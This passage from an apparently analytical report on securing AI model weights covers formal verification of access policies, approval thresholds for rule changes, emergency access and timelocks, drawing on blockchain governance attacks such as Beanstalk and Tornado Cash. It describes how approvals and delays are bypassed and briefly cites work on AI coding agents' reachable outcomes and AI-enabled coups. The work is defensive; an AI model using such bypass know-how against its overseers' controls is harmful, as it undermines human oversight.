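The company adds a second practice model in `atlas-mini-2`, and an engineer shortens the pattern in the second rule to `atlas*` so that testers can read both. The edit deletes six characters and doesn't touch the rule about approvals. For a request by account *u* to read file *s* with *n* custodians' approvals, the two policies are:

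- P: (*s* begins with "atlas/" ∧ *n* ≥ 2) ∨ (*s* begins with "atlas-mini/" ∧ *u* ∈ testers)
- P′: (*s* begins with "atlas/" ∧ *n* ≥ 2) ∨ (*s* begins with "atlas" ∧ *u* ∈ testers)

The solver can return *s* = "atlas/weights", *n* = 0 and any tester as *u*. The old policy refused this request because nobody had approved it and the file is outside the practice folder. The new policy allows it because "atlas/weights" begins with "atlas", so any tester can now read the strongest model's weights without anyone's approval.

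If the engineer had written `atlas-mini*`, the solver would still have found a newly allowed request, a read of the second practice model, which the engineer meant to allow. Comparing two versions of a policy shows that access has grown, but not whether anyone wanted it to. To tell intended access from unintended access, someone has to write an invariant, a statement that must stay true after every rule change, such as "nobody can read a file in `atlas/` with fewer than two approvals". The solver then looks for a request that the new policy allows and the invariant forbids. It would accept `atlas-mini*` and reject `atlas*`.

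### Comparing policies without an invariant

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, an early tool that could do both kinds of check. It turned each policy into a decision diagram instead of using an SMT solver. The diagram is a graph in which each step tests one fact about the request and each path ends in a decision. For change-impact analysis, Margrave merged the diagrams of an old and a new policy into one whose paths end in a pair of decisions, such as "deny before, permit now".

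The main example is a university's policy on grades. Professors assign both internal and final grades, and students must never assign final ones. A careless edit gives teaching assistants the same rights as professors. Margrave lists eight combinations of role, action and grade that the edit newly permits, four of which involve final grades. An administrator who expected the edit to affect only internal grades could see the mistake in that list without having written an invariant.

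This is useful because, as Fisler and colleagues point out, organisations rarely manage to write down every property they care about. However, it relies on a person reading the list carefully. Eight lines are easy to read, but a change to a large company's policy might produce thousands.

### Amazon's checks

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates Amazon Web Services (AWS) access policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Some customers had been searching their policies for suspicious text, such as wildcards, which can miss problems because it ignores how rules interact. Zelkova compares what two policies allow and reports whether the first is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable.

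Customers can use the policy language they already know to write an invariant as a boundary policy, which sets an upper limit on what other policies may allow. If a university wants course files to be readable only from its own network, its boundary policy allows file reads from that network and every other action from anywhere. A real policy can exceed this boundary only by allowing a file read from outside the network, so any counterexample breaks the university's rule.

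Backes and colleagues also give an example of a fault that is hard to spot by reading a policy. One policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from one named source. A second policy is almost identical, but its comparison operator checks the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly marks the second queue as open to the world.

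Amazon has let customers check proposed changes to access policies since 2023. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), security teams can automatically approve policies that pass and review those that fail more closely. AWS later added checks for public access and for access to critical assets (AWS, 2024). An AI developer could use these checks to send reviewers only the changes that loosen access.

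However, a check for new access would pass a rule that refuses every request from the custodians, since it grants nothing new. To catch lockouts like those described earlier, the developer should also search for requests that the old policy allowed and the new one refuses.

The result also depends on which policy the check uses for comparison. AWS's documentation for one such check, *CheckNoNewAccess*, describes comparing an updated policy with the existing one, but customers can supply a fixed reference policy instead. If the developer always compares with the previous version, every loosening that a reviewer approves becomes part of the standard for the next comparison.

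### Several policies at once

A request in Amazon's cloud often depends on more than one policy, and the results of checking each separately can't simply be combined. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show this with a role called Ace, in one company's account, that wants to read photos in another company's storage. Ace's own policy permits the read in both of these cases:

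- The storage has no policy. Amazon refuses the request.
- The storage policy grants access to Ace's company as a whole, without naming Ace. Amazon allows the request, because the company has passed its access on to Ace.

In both cases, checking the storage policy alone shows that it does not let Ace in, and checking Ace's own policy alone shows that it does. The correct decisions for the two cases are opposite, so no rule for combining the separate results can always be right. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows how access passes from one account to another, using Zelkova for the individual policies.

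They then ran about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests through both their model and Amazon's real software, and the two agreed every time. Amazon's public documentation did not cover two unusual cases, and Amazon has since revised it. A checker built from the old documentation alone might have got those cases wrong.

One team at Amazon uses the tool before changing its organisation-wide deny rules, to check that a change won't allow access that should never happen or remove permissions that applications need. In 2025 the tool was still an internal service, although Barnett and colleagues said they were building versions for customers.

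Companies can also build their own checkers. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe one that the software company Stedi built with Microsoft's solver Z3. It checks a single restriction, that Stedi's own staff can never reach customers' data. An AI developer's restriction on access to its weights would be similar. The work may be harder outside Amazon's cloud, since *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to Microsoft's Azure.

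### Cedar

Amazon also designed a policy language, Cedar, to be easy to analyse. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they left out features such as general loops so that a solver could give exact answers. Their translation of policies into formulas is sound, meaning that the solver misses no counterexample, and complete, meaning that every counterexample it finds could really occur.

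A solver may raise a false alarm based on a situation in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, unless the formulas rule it out. Cedar doesn't allow such circles, but a formula that forbids them for all possible teams makes the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy refers to only a finite number of users, teams and assets, so they only had to forbid circles among those.

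In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe how they checked the software that applies the rules. They wrote a model of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that the model never allows a request unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. The model has about 1,700 lines, against nearly 16,000 in the production code. Every day they run millions of random policies and requests through both the model and the production code and look for disagreements. They found four bugs while trying to prove the model correct and another 21 through testing, including one in an outside package that Cedar used to read internet addresses. Testing is needed as well as proof because the production code can still depart from the model.

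In June 2025 AWS released Cedar Analysis, a free toolkit for comparing Cedar policies (AWS News, *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, 2025). AWS says it can check whether a change grants new, unintended permissions and whether a new rule could accidentally deny all access. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) warns that subtle errors in translating policies into formulas can silently make such an analysis unsound, and that testing often misses them. It presents a framework in Lean for building analyses whose correctness a computer has checked.

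| System | What it compares | Published speed | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margrave (2005) | Two versions of a policy | 2 milliseconds for the rules of a conference-management program | Possible bugs in that program |
| Zelkova (2018) | Two Amazon policies | 99% of a million questions within 160 milliseconds | No figure given |
| Amazon's multi-policy tool (2025) | Sets of Amazon policies | 99% of a million questions within 349 milliseconds | Two gaps in Amazon's documentation |
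| Cedar (2024) | Two sets of Cedar policies | 75 milliseconds on average | 25 bugs in Cedar itself |

The people who built each system reported its figures, and they used different questions and computers, so the table can't be used to rank the systems by speed. Based on the table, a check would add less than a second to most pull requests. Amazon was already running Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day in 2018. The figures cover the speed and quality of the tools, but not how many harmful changes they stopped.

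The speed is surprising because Zelkova's problem is PSPACE-complete, so some questions may take extremely long to answer. Such questions rarely arise with real policies. Backes and colleagues found that two leading solvers could not settle whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, which is only one character shorter, so they wrote a third solver for such patterns. *CloudSec* (2023) also reports sudden slowdowns in two widely used solvers.

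Automated reasoning may be especially useful when AI writes the policy, because a solver examines what the rules allow and doesn't share the blind spots that a second copy of the model might have. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) applies solver-based methods to policies written by language models and summarises the requests those policies allow. The advantage is smaller if the same model also writes the invariants.

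### Three invariants for the fictional developer

| Invariant | Can a check of one policy decide it? |
|---|---|
| No one can read the strongest model's weights without approval from two custodians | Yes, if a single policy decides every read |
| No identity administrator's account can read the weights by any route | No. The answer depends on the policies for the file, the decryption key and the account, and on any organisation-wide deny rules |
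| No series of permitted rule changes lets one person read the weights alone | No. The question is about what administrators could do next, not what the current rules allow |

Checking the invariant about two custodians would catch an administrator who lowers the approval threshold to one. Checking the invariant about administrators' accounts requires a tool like the one Barnett and colleagues built. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide the invariant about series of changes for every system, but the expansion can decide it for a developer this small.

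An administrator can defeat the check on custodians without breaking the invariant. One person who controls two custodian accounts can use both to approve the same read. The policy still requires two approvals, so the proof remains correct. Unless the developer also controls who can join the custodian group, each of the five administrators can still act alone.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof usually doesn't cover group membership. Cedar's tools can show that two sets of policies are equivalent, meaning that both allow the same requests given the same users and groups, but they don't check whether the right people are in the groups.

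A proof can depend on assumptions about people. In Fisler and colleagues' university example, the policy met the invariants only after they assumed that nobody was both a professor and a student. When they later let professors' relatives take courses, Margrave found that a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive final grades. They had to add the assumption that no one holds both the professor and relative roles. At the fictional developer, a proof might similarly assume that no custodian is also an administrator, and somebody would have to make sure that this stays true.

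*Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) extends such analysis to policies whose environment changes over time, and identifies several questions that an algorithm can always answer. This helps a developer foresee the effects of a membership change, but people still decide whom to admit.

Labels can cause the same problem. In an experiment in *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), edits that only reclassified data changed what the rules allowed and still passed a check of the policy's text. The proof also applies only to the version the software checked, so the developer has to repeat it after every edit. Even then, the live system may no longer match the file.

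A policy check also doesn't normally follow data after an authorised read. Suppose two custodians approve a job that loads the weights, and the job saves a copy in a shared folder that 60 engineers can open. Every request obeys the rules. Researchers call this an information flow problem, and *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) says its authors knew of no earlier work verifying information flow for the cloud policies that govern internet-connected devices.

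### Choosing and guarding the invariants

Someone has to decide what the software should prove, and small differences in wording can matter. Amazon needed a precise definition of a "public" policy so that it could block public access with one setting. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that Amazon treats a policy as public if it gives access to anyone outside a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users. But a policy that trusts a range of internet addresses can look public if each address is counted separately.

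An administrator who wanted to keep a way to access the weights could propose the invariant "nobody outside the company can read the weights". It sounds strict and the solver might prove it, but it doesn't restrict insiders.

Few customers have the skills to write invariants from scratch, according to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, the summary of a talk about Amazon's Access Analyzer. The tool therefore works out who has access, and the customer marks which findings are intended. This is much easier, although a busy customer might mark a mistake as intended.

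Someone could also weaken an invariant or remove the check, as with the automated tests in the previous section. The developer could keep the invariants in a separate repository that the identity administrators can't edit, and have the deployment account refuse any policy without a signed result showing that it passed the check. The account should also refuse a policy if the solver runs out of time, because an attacker could write a rule that is too complicated to analyse.

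A reasonable reply is that this makes the problem easier, because policies change constantly, while a developer may need only a few invariants and may rarely have to change them. Fisler and colleagues' example offers some support. Their policy went through seven versions, while the three original invariants stayed the same and one was added. But they also had to add three assumptions, so a developer that guarded only the invariants would have missed part of what the proof relied on.

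Invariants are also hardest to defend when they block something the developer wants to do. If the fictional developer decided that automated tests needed to read the weights at weekends, it would have to weaken the invariant about two custodians or give up the tests. Anyone who could edit the invariant alone could make that choice for the company and then change the policy without any warning from the solver, so the developer should count that person among those who can act alone. Still, a proposal to change one of three sentences is much easier to notice and understand than one more edit among hundreds of routine changes.

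## Should changing a rule need more approval than using it?

Changing an access rule should need at least as many approvals as the action it controls. Otherwise someone could avoid the approvals by changing the rule. Whether a rule change should need more approvals depends on what an attacker wants, how many people the change affects and whether one person can put pressure on every approver.

### The weakest route

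There are often several routes to an asset, and each requires a certain number of people. According to the weakest-route principle, the real approval requirement is the smallest of these numbers.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, give a precise definition. They call a group a minimal sufficient coalition if its members can bring about an outcome together but could not do so if any one of them dropped out. If H(*x*) is the set of all such coalitions for an outcome *x*, the number of people it really takes is

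m(*x*) = min { |S| : S ∈ H(*x*) }.

For reading the weights at the fictional developer, H(*x*) contains 66 pairs of custodians, five single identity administrators and two single owners. Because an administrator or owner can act alone, m(*x*) = 1, and the two-person rule is in practice a one-person rule. Requiring three custodians, or all 12, would not change this.

Chen and colleagues applied the measure to three AI coding agents, considering 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the project's folder. The participants were the user, the AI assistant and sometimes a second model that reviews the assistant's actions. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing, but a single participant could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode because other routes stayed open. Gemini CLI's planning mode closed most of the routes, reducing the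 number of such outcomes from 552 to 76.

This measure counts only the number of participants, so a reviewer who approves everything counts as much as a careful one, and two people who report to the same manager count as two.

Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, had a similar weakness. Seven of 12 people could change its software after a delay of about two weeks. A second group with a higher threshold was meant to stop malicious changes, but it had the same 12 members. If seven agreed on a harmful change, the other five were too few to stop it. According to a post on the governance site Goverland, the network was only as secure as the threshold of seven.

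### What the numbers support

Suppose, as before, that a thief has a 1% chance of getting into any one account, independently of the others. The chance of getting into at least *k* of *n* accounts is

P(*n*, *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* accounts from *n*. For the fictional developer, the formula gives the 0.6% and 6.8% reported earlier: P(12, 2) for the custodians' route and P(7, 1) for the seven people who can change the policy. The chance that at least one route is open to the thief is about 7.4%.

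If any two of the seven must approve every rule change, including the appointment of administrators and owners, the chance that either route is open falls by almost nine-tenths, to 0.8%. The chance of a thief controlling two of the seven is about 0.2%. Requiring three approvals cuts the risk from the policy route to 0.003%, but the overall chance only falls to 0.6% because the custodians' route is still there.

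These figures support equal approval. The case for more approval depends on a changed rule doing more harm than an improper read, because the change is lasting, broad and hard to notice.

The breadth of a change can matter more than the number of people who approved it. When 200 engineers join the 12 custodians, as in the earlier example, the chance that a thief gets into at least two accounts, enough for a read, rises from 0.6% to about 63%. If the administrators instead lower the threshold for reads from two custodians to one, the chance that a thief gets into enough accounts rises to 11%. Either change can happen without an attack on the process for changing rules, if two honest administrators approve the edit too quickly.

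A loosened rule also exposes every later model that it covers, and the reads it permits look ordinary in the log, as explained earlier.

But a thief who wants only one model needs to read it only once, so it matters little that the rule would have stayed loose for another year. Requiring more approval to change a rule is more useful against someone who wants each new model, or who needs repeated access to tamper with one.

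With two approvals on both routes, the policy route is about a third as likely to succeed as the custodians' route. It therefore causes more expected harm only if a successful rule change does more than about three times as much damage as a successful improper read. That seems plausible for a developer that trains several important models a year under one policy, but the 1% chance is invented and nobody has measured the damage.

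### When one person can press every approver

The calculation assumes that the thief's success with one account makes success with another no more likely. This is wrong if a chief executive can order all seven people to approve a change, or replace those who refuse. Suppose there is a probability *c* that something of this kind wins over all the insiders at once. The chance that a bad change gets through becomes

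*c* + (1 − *c*) × P(*n*, *k*).

The table uses *c* = 1% and adds a design in which one of three outside approvers must also agree. It assumes that the chief executive has no power over the outsiders and that each has the usual 1% chance of being compromised.

| Approval needed for a rule change | Chance of a bad change, accounts independent | Chance with 1% risk of pressure on all seven insiders | Fewest people who can block a change |
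|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of seven insiders | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7 |
| Any two of seven insiders | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6 |
| Any three of seven insiders | 0.003% | 1.0% | 5 |
| Two of seven insiders and one of three outsiders | 0.006% | 0.04% | 3 |

If the accounts are independent, adding a third insider as an approver is slightly better than adding an outsider. If the chief executive can pressure all the insiders, a third insider hardly helps, while an outsider makes a bad change more than 25 times less likely.

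Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a short version of the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends that a developer's security hold up against its own senior executives. Requiring more employees to approve a rule change does not achieve that.

Some blockchain networks already require outside approvers. Rollups are networks that process transactions on behalf of Ethereum, and many have a security council that can override the software. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a stage of development at which an override needs the approval of 75% of the council, or at least six of eight members. Enough members to block an override must come from outside the organisation that runs the network, which means three on a council of eight. Base, the rollup of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, adopted these requirements in 2025 and added 11 independent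 members to its council.

Outside approvers help only if they are willing to refuse. L2BEAT, which assesses the security of blockchain rollups, reports that the operator of one network can't count on any council member to sign automatically, and that members often debate proposals at length. The members are publicly known and rotate, and anyone can apply to join.

An AI developer would find this arrangement harder to copy. Blockchain software and proposed changes to it are usually public, whereas a developer's access rules are confidential, and its outside approvers would become targets for spies. The approvers might not need to see much, though, because a build server can produce a one-line summary of a change's effect, which contains most of what they have to judge.

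An internal audit team could also approve rule changes. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that such teams report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from management, but cite a concern that this independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Auditors who approved rule changes would also be auditing their own decisions, so a board member or someone the board appoints may be a better choice. If the chief executive can dismiss that person or controls the board, the developer is back in the situation described in the third row of the table.

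### Thresholds, teams and the direction of a change

If *k* of *n* people must approve a change, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. Raising the threshold makes harmful changes harder to approve but necessary ones easier to block. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a 13-member council that needed ten votes to reverse fraudulent claims on a network's funds. An attacker could have prevented a reversal by bribing four members to do nothing. If the council had needed all 13 votes, bribing one would have been enough.

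The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), discussed earlier, sets requirements for who the approvers are as well as how many. Every dual authorisation for operations on weights must include at least one custodian with the highest internal clearance. The standard describes two-person approval as particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting staff.

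Drawing approvers from different teams has a similar purpose, but it can backfire if the second team is large. Suppose a rule change needs one of the five identity administrators and any one of the 12 custodians. If accounts are compromised independently, the chance that a thief controls an account on each team is 0.56%, compared with 0.2% for any two of the seven people who can now edit the policy. With all 12 custodians eligible, the second team helps only if pressure or carelessness would otherwise affect the whole identity team at once. If the developer named just two custodians for this duty, the chance would fall to 0.1%.

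Approval can also depend on whether a change loosens or tightens a rule. Under asymmetric approval, one person can tighten a rule immediately, but several people must approve loosening it. This makes it harder to permit a harmful action while avoiding delays in tightening, where the danger is often that nobody acts in time. The solvers described in the previous section can automatically identify whether a change loosens or tightens a rule.

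Tightening can also cause harm. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* explains that Scroll, another rollup, lets a small group pause the whole network in an emergency. Only a majority of the security council could restart it, so a minority could have kept it stopped by refusing to vote. Scroll responded by giving a minority of the council the power to restart the network.

The same problem would arise at an AI developer. Deleting a colleague's administrator account, as Rhyne did to 13 people, only removes permissions, so a solver would classify it as tightening. The developer therefore has to treat changes to who can edit permissions as a separate category.

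At the fictional developer, a workable version might be:

- One administrator can suspend an account or stop all reads of the weights.
- Two can restore what a suspension removed, and two must approve the permanent removal of any administrator.
- Loosening the rule on the strongest model takes two of the seven and an outside approver.

The developer can also enforce part of the requirement with cryptography instead of through the policy. Thiergart and colleagues mention cryptographic methods of splitting knowledge. In one such method, each custodian holds a share of the decryption key, and any two shares reconstruct the key, but one share alone reveals nothing about it. An administrator who lowered the threshold in the policy would then gain nothing, because the software could not rebuild the key from a single share. This protects stored copies of the weights but not the copies on the servers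 that answer customers, which must be unencrypted, so whoever runs those servers still has a route to the weights.

### What cloud services cover

Several cloud providers offer multi-party approval, which blocks selected administrative actions until other people approve them. The protection is weak if a single administrator can change the feature's settings.

Amazon's version handles this well. An approval team has three to 20 members and needs at least two approvals. AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval* explains that an administrator chooses the first approvers and how many approvals are required, but the team must approve later changes to either. Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, can require a second administrator to approve changes to roles and approval policies. Unchained's *Team approval policies* describes how the company, which helps businesses secure bitcoin,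 extended team approval from transactions alone to new users, changed permissions and changes to the approval policy.

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, which grants temporary access, lets some customers require two levels of approval, each with up to five approvals, according to *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*. People with the service's administrator role manage these rules, and *View, update, and delete entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* says the list of approvers can change even while requests are waiting. A company could require ten approvals and still depend on one person who can replace the approvers, unless it also controls what that person does.

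An administrator might also be able to pose as an approver. In February, AWS (2026) began requiring approvers to enter a one-time code, sent by email, before their vote counts. It explained that administrators of its sign-in service could otherwise bypass the approval feature by resetting approvers' credentials or changing how they log in. Someone who also controls the approvers' email might still get through. At the data company Snowflake, according to the cloud consultancy Classmethod, the permission that protects the approval rule also covers changes to single sign-on, since those settings determine whom the system accepts as an approver. The approval software can also have flaws. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-1969* describes one in an Amazon access tool that let a user fake an approval.

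Even a well-protected feature covers only certain actions. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* lists six groups of settings in Google Workspace, its office software, that can require a second administrator's approval. In June, Google (2025) said the feature was off by default. In December, Google (2025) extended it to exports from Vault, where companies keep records for legal purposes, but not to exports that a program requests through the API. An AI developer with a similar gap would require a second approval when a person changed a rule in the control panel, but not when a script made the same change.

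Google also requires approvers to have the right to make the change themselves. This makes them likely to understand the change, which is also an aim of NIST's control CM-5(4). But an outside director could not serve as an approver without receiving the rights that the developer wants to limit.

### Objections to requiring more approval

*Approval slows the response to emergencies.* NIST advises organisations to weigh this risk where safety depends on an immediate response. A commenter in *Security Council*, a discussion on the governance forum of the rollup Optimism, points out that members live in different time zones and may be asleep when a bug needs fixing. The commenter expects six of eight members to be easier to assemble than nine of 12. That holds if each member has an even chance of being reachable, since at least six of eight would be available 14% of the time and at least nine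 of 12 only 7%.

Smaller thresholds are much easier to meet. On the same assumption, at least two of seven people are available 94% of the time, and at least three are available 77% of the time. Asymmetric approval also removes much of the delay, because it lets one person cut off access, which is the usual first response to an attack. It doesn't help when fixing an outage requires granting more access. A company can keep two approvers on call for such cases, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* recommends defining clear approval processes in advance to limit delays.

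*People approve by habit.* Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, described earlier, suggests that reviewers who almost never see a harmful request stop looking for one. Grimes adds in *Google's Multi-Party Approval Process Is Great, but Not Unphishable* that an attacker can deceive the second administrator as well as the first. Neither source measures how often administrators approve bad rule changes.

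This objection is a reason not to add approvers who pay little attention. Three reviewers who each independently catch 20% of harmful changes together catch 49%, fewer than one careful reviewer who catches 60%. Each of the three may also assume that the others have checked. The remedies suggested earlier, fewer requests and a plain statement of each one's effect, make careful review more likely. An inattentive approver gives little protection against a thief, but at least a second person learns from the request that somebody wants to change the rule.

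*The company may lock itself out when approvers leave.* If the fictional developer needed all three outsiders to agree and one resigned, nobody could loosen the rule on the weights or even appoint a replacement. Amazon recommends setting the threshold below the number of approvers. AWS's *Update an approval team* explains that members can remove inactive colleagues and add new ones as long as enough active members remain to meet the threshold. The team has 24 hours to approve the change and the new members have another 24 to accept, so replacing someone can take two days. If too few active members remain, the customer needs a separate recovery process, which counts as another route to changing the rule.

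Regular tests can find unresponsive approvers earlier. Amazon marks a team as unhealthy if a member has gone 90 days without responding to a request, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test approvals that show who still responds.

*Emergency access becomes the new weakest route.* This objection is the hardest to answer because each of the others creates pressure for a way around the approvals. Emergency access, also called break-glass access, lets people skip normal approval in a crisis, with a review afterwards. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, an internal guide at the marketing software company Emarsys, requires engineers to get a colleague's or manager's agreement during business hours. During on-call hours, they get full access without approval, for a limited time and with an audit record. If on-call hours are all those outside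 a 40-hour working week, this exception applies for about three-quarters of the week.

That may be a sensible trade for a company whose worst emergency is an outage, but an audit afterwards comes too late if someone has already copied the model weights. If the fictional developer let any of eight on-call engineers use such a route alone, a thief would have a 7.7% chance of getting in through it. That is higher than the 6.8% chance through the seven people who can edit the policy today, so requiring approval for rule changes would not have reduced the risk.

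Requiring any two of the eight engineers would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. The developer can also reduce the damage by limiting what emergency access allows. Engineers fixing an outage usually need to restart servers or restore an earlier configuration, and neither requires permission to copy the weights to another machine or edit the access policy. The access should expire within hours, and using it should immediately alert people outside the on-call team. Keeping two engineers on call costs more than keeping one, but the developer needs the second only for the systems that hold its strongest models.

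## What does a delay between approval and effect achieve?

An activation delay is a fixed wait between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. Blockchain developers call it a timelock. The delay gives people who took no part in the approval a chance to stop a mistake or a theft. It helps only if somebody reads the change, understands it and has the power to stop it.

### From approval to effect

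Suppose the fictional developer puts a seven-day delay on any change that loosens the rule on its strongest model. Two administrators then approve a proposal to let a single custodian authorise a read. The change goes through five steps:

1. **Queue.** The software stores the text of the approved change and the earliest time at which it can take effect.
2. **Notice.** It sends a description of the change to a list of reviewers, and to the people whose accounts proposed and approved it. If a thief used one of those accounts, its owner can find out here.
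3. **Wait.** The old rule stays in force, so a read still needs two custodians.
4. **Veto or cancel.** Someone with a veto can remove the change from the queue, and the proposer can withdraw it.
5. **Execute.** If the change is still in the queue after seven days, the deployment account applies it.

An administrator who can edit the live system directly, or set the wait to zero, can bypass the delay. OpenZeppelin, a company that writes widely used blockchain code, publishes a timelock that guards against the second method. Once it is running, the only way to change the minimum delay is to queue that change and wait out the existing delay.

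Removing a delay can quickly leave a system exposed. On 27 March 2026, Drift, a financial service on the Solana blockchain, moved its security council to an arrangement in which two of five members could act without a timelock (an enforced delay), according to the security company QuillAudits. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported that an intruder took over the council's powers on 1 April and stole about $280 million. A delay might not have saved the money, but it would have given Drift time to react.

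### How Compound changes its program

Blockchain projects provide the best public evidence on delays because anyone can read their code, their proposals and the record of what happened. Many issue tokens that let holders propose changes to the project's code and vote on them, usually with one vote per token. If a proposal gets enough votes, the software makes the change.

Compound, a lending service, divides this work between its COMP token, a voting contract called the governor, and a timelock. Anyone with 25,000 COMP delegated to them can make a proposal. Each proposal goes through two days of review, three days of voting, and two days in the timelock, so a change takes at least a week.

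A blogger who writes as cursedid0l explains that the timelock is the real administrator of Compound's lending contracts. The governor can only queue, execute or cancel actions in the timelock. Compound kept the same timelock when it replaced its governor. The permission-editing right therefore belongs to a program that must wait at least two days before acting. The fictional developer could copy this by giving the right to edit the live policy only to the deployment account, which would reject any loosening change that had not waited long enough.

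In an early version of Compound's governor contract, which OpenZeppelin (2020) audited, an account called the guardian could cancel any proposal that had not yet been executed. The next version removed the guardian, according to its description on Tally, a website for following and casting votes. Proposers could still cancel their own proposals.

### Beanstalk's misplaced wait

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady price. On 17 April 2022 an attacker passed a proposal that emptied its funds. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the loss at about $77 million, counting only assets other than Beanstalk's own.

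Beanstalk did have a delay. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that ordinary proposals had to complete a full voting period, but a proposal could be carried out through an emergency route if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. The attacker filed a proposal on 16 April and the next day took out a flash loan, which the borrower repays within the same transaction. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on token-governed projects, puts the loan at about $1 billion. The loan gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, and the proposal took effect at once.

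Anyone could have read the proposal during that day. According to its description, it would donate money to Ukraine, but a reader who compared this with the code could have seen that the code did something else. The developers could probably have stopped the proposal, since they shut off governance soon after the theft. But until the final transaction, it probably seemed to have little support.

The 24 hours ran from the filing of the proposal, and the proposal took effect as soon as the deciding votes were cast. If the 24 hours had started when the proposal reached its majority, everyone would have had a day to look at a proposal that was about to succeed.

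*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) notes that Beanstalk also had no holding period, so newly acquired tokens carried votes immediately. An AI developer could require new approvers to wait before their approvals count. That would slow down an owner who appointed two accounts under their own control and used both to approve a change. After the attack, Beanstalk handed control to a multisig, an account that acts only when several people sign.

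### Tornado Cash and the code that changed

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. On 20 May 2023 an attacker took control of its governance with a proposal that closely resembled one the token holders had already accepted. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that the proposal also contained a function that let its author delete the approved code after the vote and replace it with different code. The attacker used the new code to withdraw tokens and, according to Fortune (2023), took more than $1 million from the governance system.

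Tornado Cash also had a wait between vote and effect, though reports differ on its length. When the next proposal passed, on 26 May, The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) said it would take effect in a day, while Fortune wrote that any member could carry it out over the next two days. The malicious proposal presumably faced the same rules. Any token holder could have read its code, and a careful reader might have found the extra function. A longer wait would not have helped someone who relied on its resemblance to the earlier proposal.

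The code that took effect differed from the code in the queue. A developer can prevent this by recording a checksum of the exact change when people approve it and having the deployment account reject anything that doesn't match. Even if the text stays the same, its effect can change during the wait. For example, a rule that lets "custodians" approve reads keeps the same checksum if 200 engineers join the custodian group on the third day. The build server should work out the effect again just before execution and return the change to the approvers if its effect has grown.

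Tornado Cash's smaller Nova pool was better protected than the main system. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reported that changes to the pool's contract had a seven-day timelock, which gave users time to withdraw their money. Token holders regained control of the main system only because the attacker proposed to return it.

### Seven days with nobody reading

Synthetify, a project on Solana, lost its funds in October 2023 despite a seven-day voting period. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how the attacker filed more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was paying attention. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid the theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition.

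Synthetify is an extreme case because it had been inactive since the previous December, but few people vote in busier projects either. Across the 26 projects that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, an average of only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. Far fewer people could read an AI developer's queue, and the developer would have to make reading it part of somebody's job.

### A change that opponents stopped in time

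In July 2024, a group led by a large investor known as Humpy bought enough COMP to pass a proposal that many other holders opposed, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Proposal 289 would have moved 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into a vault that the group controlled. Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* that it passed on 28 July with nearly 52% of the votes.

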